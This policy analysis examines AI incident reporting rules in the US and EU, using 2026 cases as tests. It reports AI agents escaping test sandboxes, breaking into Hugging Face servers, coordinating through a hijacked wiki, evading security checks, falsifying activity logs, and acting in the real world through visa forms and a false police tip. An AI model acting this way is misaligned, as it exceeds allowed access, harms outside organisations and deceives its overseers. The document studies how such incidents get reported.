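The texts may be vague because every signatory had to accept them. None of the parties has said so, but the Accord's history suggests it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been planning a group to set AI standards, and Mowshowitz writes that Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company actively opposed it. All six then signed the Accord. He calls its provisions so basic that it is hard to imagine a company admitting it had no internal controls. A text that needs the agreement of both supporters and opponents of common standards will probably require little that any of them dislikes.

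A unanimous agreement can still include dates. On 3 December the six companies and the administration agreed a timetable for the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will aim to meet by that second date too. None of the announced milestones covers incident reporting. The companies will evidently accept deadlines for setting up their own controls, but a deadline for reporting incidents is more intrusive, because it applies when something has gone wrong and lets outsiders judge how the company handled it.

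Another possible explanation is that there was nobody to receive the reports, because the US government had no body devoted to AI safety in July 2023. It now has CAISSI, but Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a centre with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent published research. Delo puts the budget at $15 million, but either figure is a small fraction of what Britain spends on its equivalent. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, which worries critics who want the centre's findings to be independent.

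If the body that receives incident reports is weak, it may not act on them, but that is a poor reason to leave out a deadline. Existing agencies can receive the reports. CISA already does so for cyberattacks, and California assigned AI incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which does not specialize in AI. The shortage of strong recipients matters more for diplomacy. Delo reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Neither government can pass on an incident that its own companies have not disclosed.

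Voluntary agreements also have a simpler reason to leave out compute thresholds, which is that they cover whoever signs them. A law applies to companies without their consent, so they need a threshold to know whether they are covered. California's law sets that threshold at 10^26 operations, while the Accord covers its six signatories.

A reporting deadline is most useful when missing it has consequences. The regulator can then tell when a company has broken the rule, and the company's lawyers know how long they have. Without a regulator or a penalty, a three-day deadline is only a target. A target can still be useful because journalists and customers can see when a company misses it, but that may be why companies would rather not have one.

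### Why the EU's voluntary code is different

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The AI Act still requires companies that don't sign to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign get a clearer idea of what the AI Office will accept, and in exchange they commit to reporting deadlines of between two and 15 days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed both the Code, which sets numerical limits and deadlines, and the Accord, which does not, so they cannot object to deadlines in general. The Code's numbers made an existing binding duty more predictable, whereas there was no such duty behind the Accord.

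The way the Code was written probably mattered too. Independent experts finished the text before each company decided whether to sign, so Meta could refuse without forcing them to weaken it for everyone else. The Accord was an agreement among the companies, and its political value depended on all the major ones signing.

Anthropic has since proposed a binding federal rule. Its draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. A company may prefer a duty that also binds its competitors, because if it reports alone, it gets the bad publicity while they stay silent. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so the company has other reasons to want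 it.

### The case for voluntary reporting

Voluntary schemes can start much sooner than laws. The federal agencies published their definitions eight days after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, although NIST had already held a preparatory workshop with more than 400 participants. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. Agencies can also revise guidance without going back to a legislature, which is useful while they are still learning what kinds of incidents occur.

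A voluntary scheme can also cover more. Legislators have to define reportable events narrowly enough to be fair to a company that might be fined, and the definitions in California and New York usually require a death or injury. The October practices carry no fine, so the agencies could include near misses and events that hurt nobody. A few dozen near misses could show that the same safeguard keeps failing, even if each one is trivial on its own.

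Candour is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum says that its first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but gives no examples. It is still plausible that voluntary sharing encourages candour, because an engineer may describe an embarrassing failure more frankly to a counterpart at another company than to an agency that can fine their employer. The Forum's restrictions on how members use shared information are meant to protect such exchanges.

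American aviation offers better evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they feel safe doing so. Pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Although the scheme is voluntary, it has a deadline, and pilots have a reason to meet it because doing so can spare them a penalty under a binding rule.

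AI developers' record in 2026 gives less support to the claim that voluntary reporting is fast. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications, but about five months after the first was submitted. Reuters found that companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

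## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the reporting rules?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered or misused external computer systems without anyone telling them to. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The incidents tested California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but not the laws in New York and Illinois, which had not yet taken effect.

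### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead reached the internet, shared what they found on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for answers to the test.

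The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
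| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 9 July | The intrusion begins, with a break-in at an application on another cloud platform |
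| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack seven days after the intrusion began, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it after 12 days. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. This is consistent with OpenAI's timeline, in which its own alert came three days later. OpenAI went public within about a day of its investigators making the connection.

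OpenAI also told the European Commission quickly. The Indian Express reported that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI must have done so on 20 or 21 July, since it had not known of its involvement before then. The Code of Practice's five-day limit for cyberattacks gave it until 25 July, so it met the deadline if this first contact counted as a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that the company reported the break-in to the AI Office, but gives no date.

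OpenAI's record looks worse if the timeline starts in May, when, by its own account, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the board. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and did not mention any earlier warnings. Its technical report of 26 August did mention earlier warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as describing a failure to act on several of them.

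A deadline that starts from a company's "awareness" is hard to apply when one team has seen warnings but the people responsible for security have not. This made no legal difference here because the warnings were near misses, and neither California nor the EU clearly requires developers to report near misses by themselves.

### What METR was allowed to examine

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

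OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The investigators also found that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people. Some falsified parts of their activity logs. An agent that hides its actions from its developer can delay the start of the reporting period.

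The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, so it left out the sighting in late May and ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded.

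The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence about whether OpenAI should have warned anyone sooner. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the company had decided which questions they could ask, and a regulator with a legal right to the records would not have had to accept those limits.

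### Incidents that took months to emerge

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that these tests, too, were meant to be isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, after telling the Commission. Whether it met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when its reviewers first recognised a break-in, which the Commission officials did not say.

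Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US visa form found the real one on a State Department website when the practice version failed to load. Hoefer reports that it submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic notified the department on 8 October.

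Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

OpenAI's other two incidents became public through outsiders. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another. They made roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters revealed the takeover on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says company officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

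The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The seriousness of the incident is therefore still disputed.

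The table gives a range where only the month of the event is known.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 9 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 7 and 12 days |
| Anthropic's test runs | Earliest in April | Anthropic on 30 July | 13–17 weeks for the earliest |
| German wiki | Spring, including May | Reuters on 4 September | 14–18 weeks, counting from May |
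| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers on 11 September | 15–19 weeks |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic in early October | 10–14 weeks |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic in early October | 19–23 weeks for the first |

Most of these gaps are far longer than any of the legal deadlines, but a deadline would not have shortened all of them. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip and then perhaps a week or two to tell the police. Even a 72-hour limit, counted from discovery, would have shortened only that second delay. The same limit could have made much more difference in the German wiki incident, because OpenAI knew about it for weeks and said nothing publicly.

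The list is also probably incomplete. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no failures. By mid-September Meta had disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems, and on 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. As late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

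### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August a California State Assembly committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | What was missing |
|---|---|
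| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | Any known theft of weights, and any known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Any known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Possibly that it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and possibly a materially increased catastrophic risk |

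The third kind is the closest match. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the incident was not reportable because nobody was hurt. If the model was above the compute threshold and the agents had instead attacked a hospital and injured one patient, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 4 August, 15 days after it made the connection.

Whether the incident falls under the fourth kind is less clear than officials suggested. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was designed to measure hacking, although KQED says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI had not asked its agents to falsify logs or evade its monitoring. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion does not apply, but would then have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher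 risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which might help the prosecutor. No court has considered the argument, and the state's officials evidently don't read the law this way.

Training compute may have been another obstacle to reporting, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has suggested. If OpenAI's research model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, its actions would not have been reportable in California even if someone had died. GPT-5.6 Sol's training compute would have needed a separate check. Snow could have meant either compute or harm by "the threshold", but Mission Local and KQED both attribute the result to the lack of harm.

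None of the other incidents had to be reported to the state either, because none is known to have injured anyone or done damage on the scale the law requires. New York's law was not in force, but it defines a critical safety incident the same way, so it would not have required any reports, and its 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, since software companies have minor breaches all the time and a state office could not study them all. But these agents organised themselves, broke into another company and could have reached systems that people's lives depend on. A legislature that wanted early warning of a catastrophe would presumably want that reported. State Senator Scott Wiener,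 who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, believes SB 1047 would have covered it.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because so few events are reportable, the state cannot tell from a lack of reports whether developers are obeying the law.

State officials have turned to their general powers instead. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the break-in. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general has sent it a subpoena. These steps may reveal more than an incident report would have, since SB 53 requires little more than a short statement of what happened. But the states acted only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the break-in.

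The victim of a break-in can have stricter reporting duties than the developer of the model that caused it. Under EU and British data-protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. EU cybersecurity law requires some organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Mondaq's account explains that these duties apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Hugging Face, which is based in the United States, reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

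### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

Almost all of these incidents happened during training or testing, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not apply to such a model.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep concludes that what he considers the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models that are on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

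Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also see a gap. They say current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, argues that the Act did require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. It adds that the Act may not require reports of future incidents, so whether the rules cover a serious case depends on luck.

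According to OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset, which supports both halves of that conclusion. If that model was already on sale in the EU, at least part of the incident involved a model to which Article 55 clearly applied. This argument would not have been available if the research model had acted alone, even with almost identical damage to Hugging Face.

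A broader argument does not depend on GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider, and Mondaq's summary of it includes no requirement that the incident involve a product on the market. OpenAI was already a provider because it sold advanced models in the EU. The sceptics can reply that an unreleased research model falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

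The Commission says the Act applies, but its officials have given different explanations of why. It told Tech Policy Press, a news and opinion site, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pretraining run. This is the broadest explanation, because it would let the AI Office examine how securely a developer contains a model before anything goes wrong.

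Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, made a narrower claim. He said the law can be enforced from the testing phase if a provider suffers "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market". The official who spoke to reporters in October said much the same.

The 2026 incidents would get different results under Regnier's test. Hugging Face's customers include European developers, so an attack on it could plausibly affect the EU's market. The German wiki was in an EU language but disused, which makes an economic effect harder to show. Twenty unprocessed applications for US visas and a false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly fail the test. They reveal the same weakness, a model acting in the real world when it was meant to be practising, but the EU would not be entitled to a report on them.

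Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside a real company's servers is operating in such conditions, but the phrase suggests a planned real-world trial, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test out of real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts generally think the Act does not apply to these incidents.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there is no clear consensus. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's design as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. Product law can usually wait until then because a car rarely injures anyone before it leaves the factory, but an AI model with internet access can do damage abroad before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

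OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, and so promised to manage risks during development too. But the AI Office can fine them only under the Act, so if the Act does not cover a model in testing, a company could break that part of the Code without being fined.

### Which incidents the EU heard about

Even if the Act covers models in testing, a provider has to report only "serious" incidents, and OpenAI seems to have decided for itself which ones qualified. It reported the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office had received no formal report about RubyGems, though it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly.

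That reading is defensible if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, because harmless tasks and public information do not amount to any of the harms in the Act. But the researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, which looks more like an attempted cyberattack. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks but does not clearly cover failed attempts.

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report it before it became public, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither outlet says so. Without the date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the report came "without undue delay".

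It is also unclear which deadline would have applied. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and did no measurable harm, so the incident does not fit well into either the Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches or its 15-day category for serious harm. The Next Web concludes that a model can behave for two months in ways nobody intended without clearly triggering any reporting deadline.

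Regnier used the case to warn companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures the company plans to take. This helps a company that has decided to report, but not one that is unsure whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### The Commission's questions and their results

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three test incidents.

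Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

The question about secure environments concerns the precautions a company takes before an escape, so the Commission is already asking about matters that it might have no power to enforce on the narrower reading. The legal question stays open if a company answers without objecting, but a company that refuses could end up asking the Court of Justice of the EU to settle it.

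Hardwareluxx reported that by mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. It was not publicly known whether the requests were simple requests or formal decisions. By early December the Commission still had not announced an outcome, although it was reportedly preparing formal investigations.

The AI Office's strongest powers would have had little effect on the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but this model was never on that market, and by 28 July OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can always say they have fixed the problem or moved on to another model. He thinks it is more important to ask which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggests that regulators might require limits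 on models' internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

Testing a model directly may also be slow. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The AI Office has around 125 staff, and for the incidents of 2026 it has depended largely on what the companies chose to tell it and what journalists and independent researchers found.

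## What changes when there is no binding deadline?

Without a binding deadline, a company can have no legal duty to report an incident, as under the White House Accord, or a duty with no fixed time limit, as under the AI Act's "without undue delay". Research from other fields mostly compares having a duty to report with having none. Very little of it compares short deadlines with long ones, so it supports compulsory reporting better than it supports any particular number of hours.

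### Authorities and victims learn late

Suppose an AI agent steals passwords from a logistics company on 1 March, and the agent's developer notices on 10 April. With a 72-hour deadline, the developer must tell the authority by 13 April, and the authority can then tell the logistics company to change its passwords. Without a deadline, the developer's lawyers might take until mid-June to decide what to say, and the stolen passwords would keep working for another two months.

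The deadline cannot shorten the 40 days before the developer noticed. The rules in the EU, California and New York require reports to go to authorities, so the deadline helps the victim only if somebody passes the warning on.

The best evidence on early warnings comes from American data breach laws. These require a firm that loses personal data to tell the people affected, who can then close accounts or freeze their credit. States adopted the laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had them with states that did not. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that a disclosure law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, total identity theft probably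 fell by closer to 2%.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covered about twenty years and examined the laws' provisions separately. It compared states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states. Basic notification laws reduced reports of identity theft by roughly 3–5%, while a duty to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%.

The 10% figure is the most relevant to AI because reports under AI laws also go to government, but the reason for the figure is uncertain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest that notifying regulators may deter firms from unsafe practices. Kesari's results favour provisions that help consumers protect themselves over those meant to punish firms through bad publicity.

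Other researchers dispute that these laws work. Another comparison of states found no significant change in the number of breaches or identity thefts, even where firms had to notify the attorney general. Vaaler (2023) offers some reasons to expect this in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, including that firms may accept the risk of an attack and buy insurance. The complaint data could also hide a real fall in crime, because a well-publicised breach may prompt more victims to complain.

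None of these results isolates the effect of a deadline. In an earlier draft of their study, Romanosky and colleagues describe the state laws as requiring notice "in a timely manner", which is closer to the AI Act's wording than to New York's 72 hours. The 72-hour limit in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in every member state on the same day in 2018, so there is no obvious group of similar countries to compare them with.

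### Evidence disappears

In the password example, suppose the logistics company deletes its network logs after 60 days. The logs from 1 March still exist when the 72-hour deadline expires on 13 April, but they are gone by the end of April. If the developer had noticed the theft only in May, a same-day report would have come too late to save them.

AI incidents can be especially hard to reconstruct without the original records. A model may respond differently to the same instructions a second time, and the websites it used may have changed. The developer may also have updated the model or its safeguards.

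A deadline protects evidence indirectly, by making someone start collecting it and by giving the authority a chance to ask other organisations to keep theirs. A duty to keep records protects it more directly. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) combines the two. Its proposed rules would require organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and keep the related records for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). The case for both duties rests more on how computer systems store and delete data than on measurements of how much evidence the duties save.

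### Other developers repeat the fault

One company's incident may reveal a weakness that its competitors share. If two developers isolate their tests with the same faulty software and a model escapes at one of them, a quick warning gives the other a chance to fix the fault before the same thing happens there.

Congress passed CIRCIA partly for this reason. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) explains that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is supposed to use the reports to help victims, identify trends and warn others. But the reporting duties depend on rules that CISA should have finished by October 2025. The agency sent them to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that they were still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA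 Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rules to take effect in early 2027. The 72-hour deadline that Congress chose more than four years ago has therefore not yet applied to anyone, and there are no results to examine.

Aviation shows that people can learn from each other's mistakes through voluntary reports. NASA's confidential system for pilots and other aviation workers has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim write that it regularly produces feedback on hazards and has revealed information unavailable elsewhere. However, it has always operated alongside mandatory reporting, which requires airlines to report certain accidents and collisions.

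American railways copied NASA's system with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. For aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration had involved the industry early in designing the system and offered some protection from penalties to people who reported.

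### The public record reflects what firms disclose

Without compulsory reporting, a company that looks for incidents and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. The same problem affects comparisons over time. Romanosky and colleagues warn in their draft that the number of known data breaches rises after a state passes a disclosure law, because firms report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. A government that judged its law by that number could conclude that the law had caused breaches.

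*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. AI has a similar problem. The public AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023, but volunteers had submitted them largely from news coverage. The database would therefore miss an incident that neither the company nor a journalist had disclosed.

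Israel's records of faulty medical devices may show the same pattern. Companies there promise to report problems as a condition of registering a device, because the country's Medical Devices Act of 2012 has not entered into force. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2026), in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, found that malfunctions made up only 8–10% of adverse events from 2022 to 2024, compared with about 65% in the main US database. Israeli companies may be leaving out malfunctions that harmed nobody. But the two countries also classify events differently and receive reports from different kinds of company, so Mishali and colleagues advise caution.

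Supporters of voluntary disclosure can argue that customers will reward openness, or at least punish a company for hiding a problem. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers react at all. They studied 302 stores of the American retailer Home Depot after it disclosed in 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. The breach affected every store, so they compared the 188 stores that had a competitor within three miles to the 114 that did not. If customers were angry enough to leave, the stores with a competitor nearby should have lost more business.

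Sales and store visits showed no clear fall in the 20 weeks after a retailer's security breach became public. The sales estimate is imprecise and could conceal a relative fall of about 15%, but the estimate for store visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. If customers barely react to a breach, public disclosure gives a firm little reason to improve its security, but the firm also has less to lose by being open than it may fear. Retail customers are an imperfect guide, since a bank or government agency might be quicker to drop an AI developer whose models had broken into other companies.

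### When a deadline would not have helped

Deadlines are the problem only when a company knows it must report an incident and delays. An authority may also hear nothing because the company did not notice the incident or because the law's definition excluded it.

Home Depot apparently did not know about its breach until a journalist revealed it, several months after the theft began. A 72-hour deadline that ran from awareness would have started only on the day the public found out. Better monitoring would have helped, as would a channel for banks or researchers to report what they had seen.

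Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, so firms did not report breaches in which thieves took both the data and the key to unlock it. Kesari found that states that extended their laws to encrypted data had about 10% fewer identity theft reports, roughly the same benefit as notifying a regulator.

A narrow definition of an incident can exclude many near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A law that required only reports of harm would have missed the 82%, even with a one-hour deadline. California's law leaves out near misses for most kinds of incident, and New York's shorter deadline does not solve this problem.

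American medical-device makers must report a broad set of incidents (deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of becoming aware of them. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million reports that the agency received from September 2019 to December 2022.

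| When the FDA received the report | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31–180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the manufacturer gave missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Manufacturers are known to have missed the deadline for about 600,000 reports, including 1,004 of deaths. The headline figure of 1.2 million late reports also includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could have greatly reduced late reporting by pursuing a few companies. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) similarly concludes that oversight may be needed to make firms comply with breach laws.

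Of the reports with usable dates, 84% arrived on time. The deadline's effect is unknown because the data include no comparison group without one. But researchers could count late reports only because the law had defined "late". Under a rule that requires reporting "without undue delay", they would first have to argue over whether each delay was undue.

### The costs of a deadline

Early reports can be incomplete or wrong. After three days a company may know that its model entered another organisation's system but not how it got in or whether it is still there. If the company guesses, the authority may warn the wrong people. Writing the report may also take time from the engineers who are trying to stop the incident.

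Broad rules can also produce too many reports. Kesari found that identity theft reports rose by about 5% in states that made firms disclose breaches even when the firms judged the risk to consumers to be low, possibly because people who receive too many notices stop reading them. Romanosky and colleagues also discuss this objection to broad rules in their draft.

The EU is considering a looser rule for reporting data breaches. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection and cyber reporting (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Organisations would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to create a high risk for people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The change, which is not yet law, suggests that governments think the current rule demands too many reports.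 But it is part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork for businesses, so it does not show that the notices were useless.

A flood of reports is less likely for frontier models than under CIRCIA, because few companies build them, while CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A broad duty to report near misses could still produce a lot of paperwork. If one in a thousand of the 141,000 test runs Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face break-in had contained a near miss, Anthropic alone would have had 141 to report.

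Lawyers may also discourage engineers from writing down what happened. In the United States, legal privilege can keep communications with a company's lawyers out of court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that this has helped give lawyers a dominant role in responding to cyberattacks. Their research involved 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear the records will be used against them. As a small example of this caution, Mondaq's advice on CIRCIA suggests that companies run practice drills under outside lawyers to help keep the results privileged.

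This problem comes from the threat of lawsuits, so it would remain without a deadline. A deadline could make it worse if the company has to give a detailed explanation before its lawyers know how much liability it faces. The researchers propose giving companies more confidentiality while requiring them to collect and share forensic evidence. A company could then speak more freely but could not avoid the subject by keeping no records.

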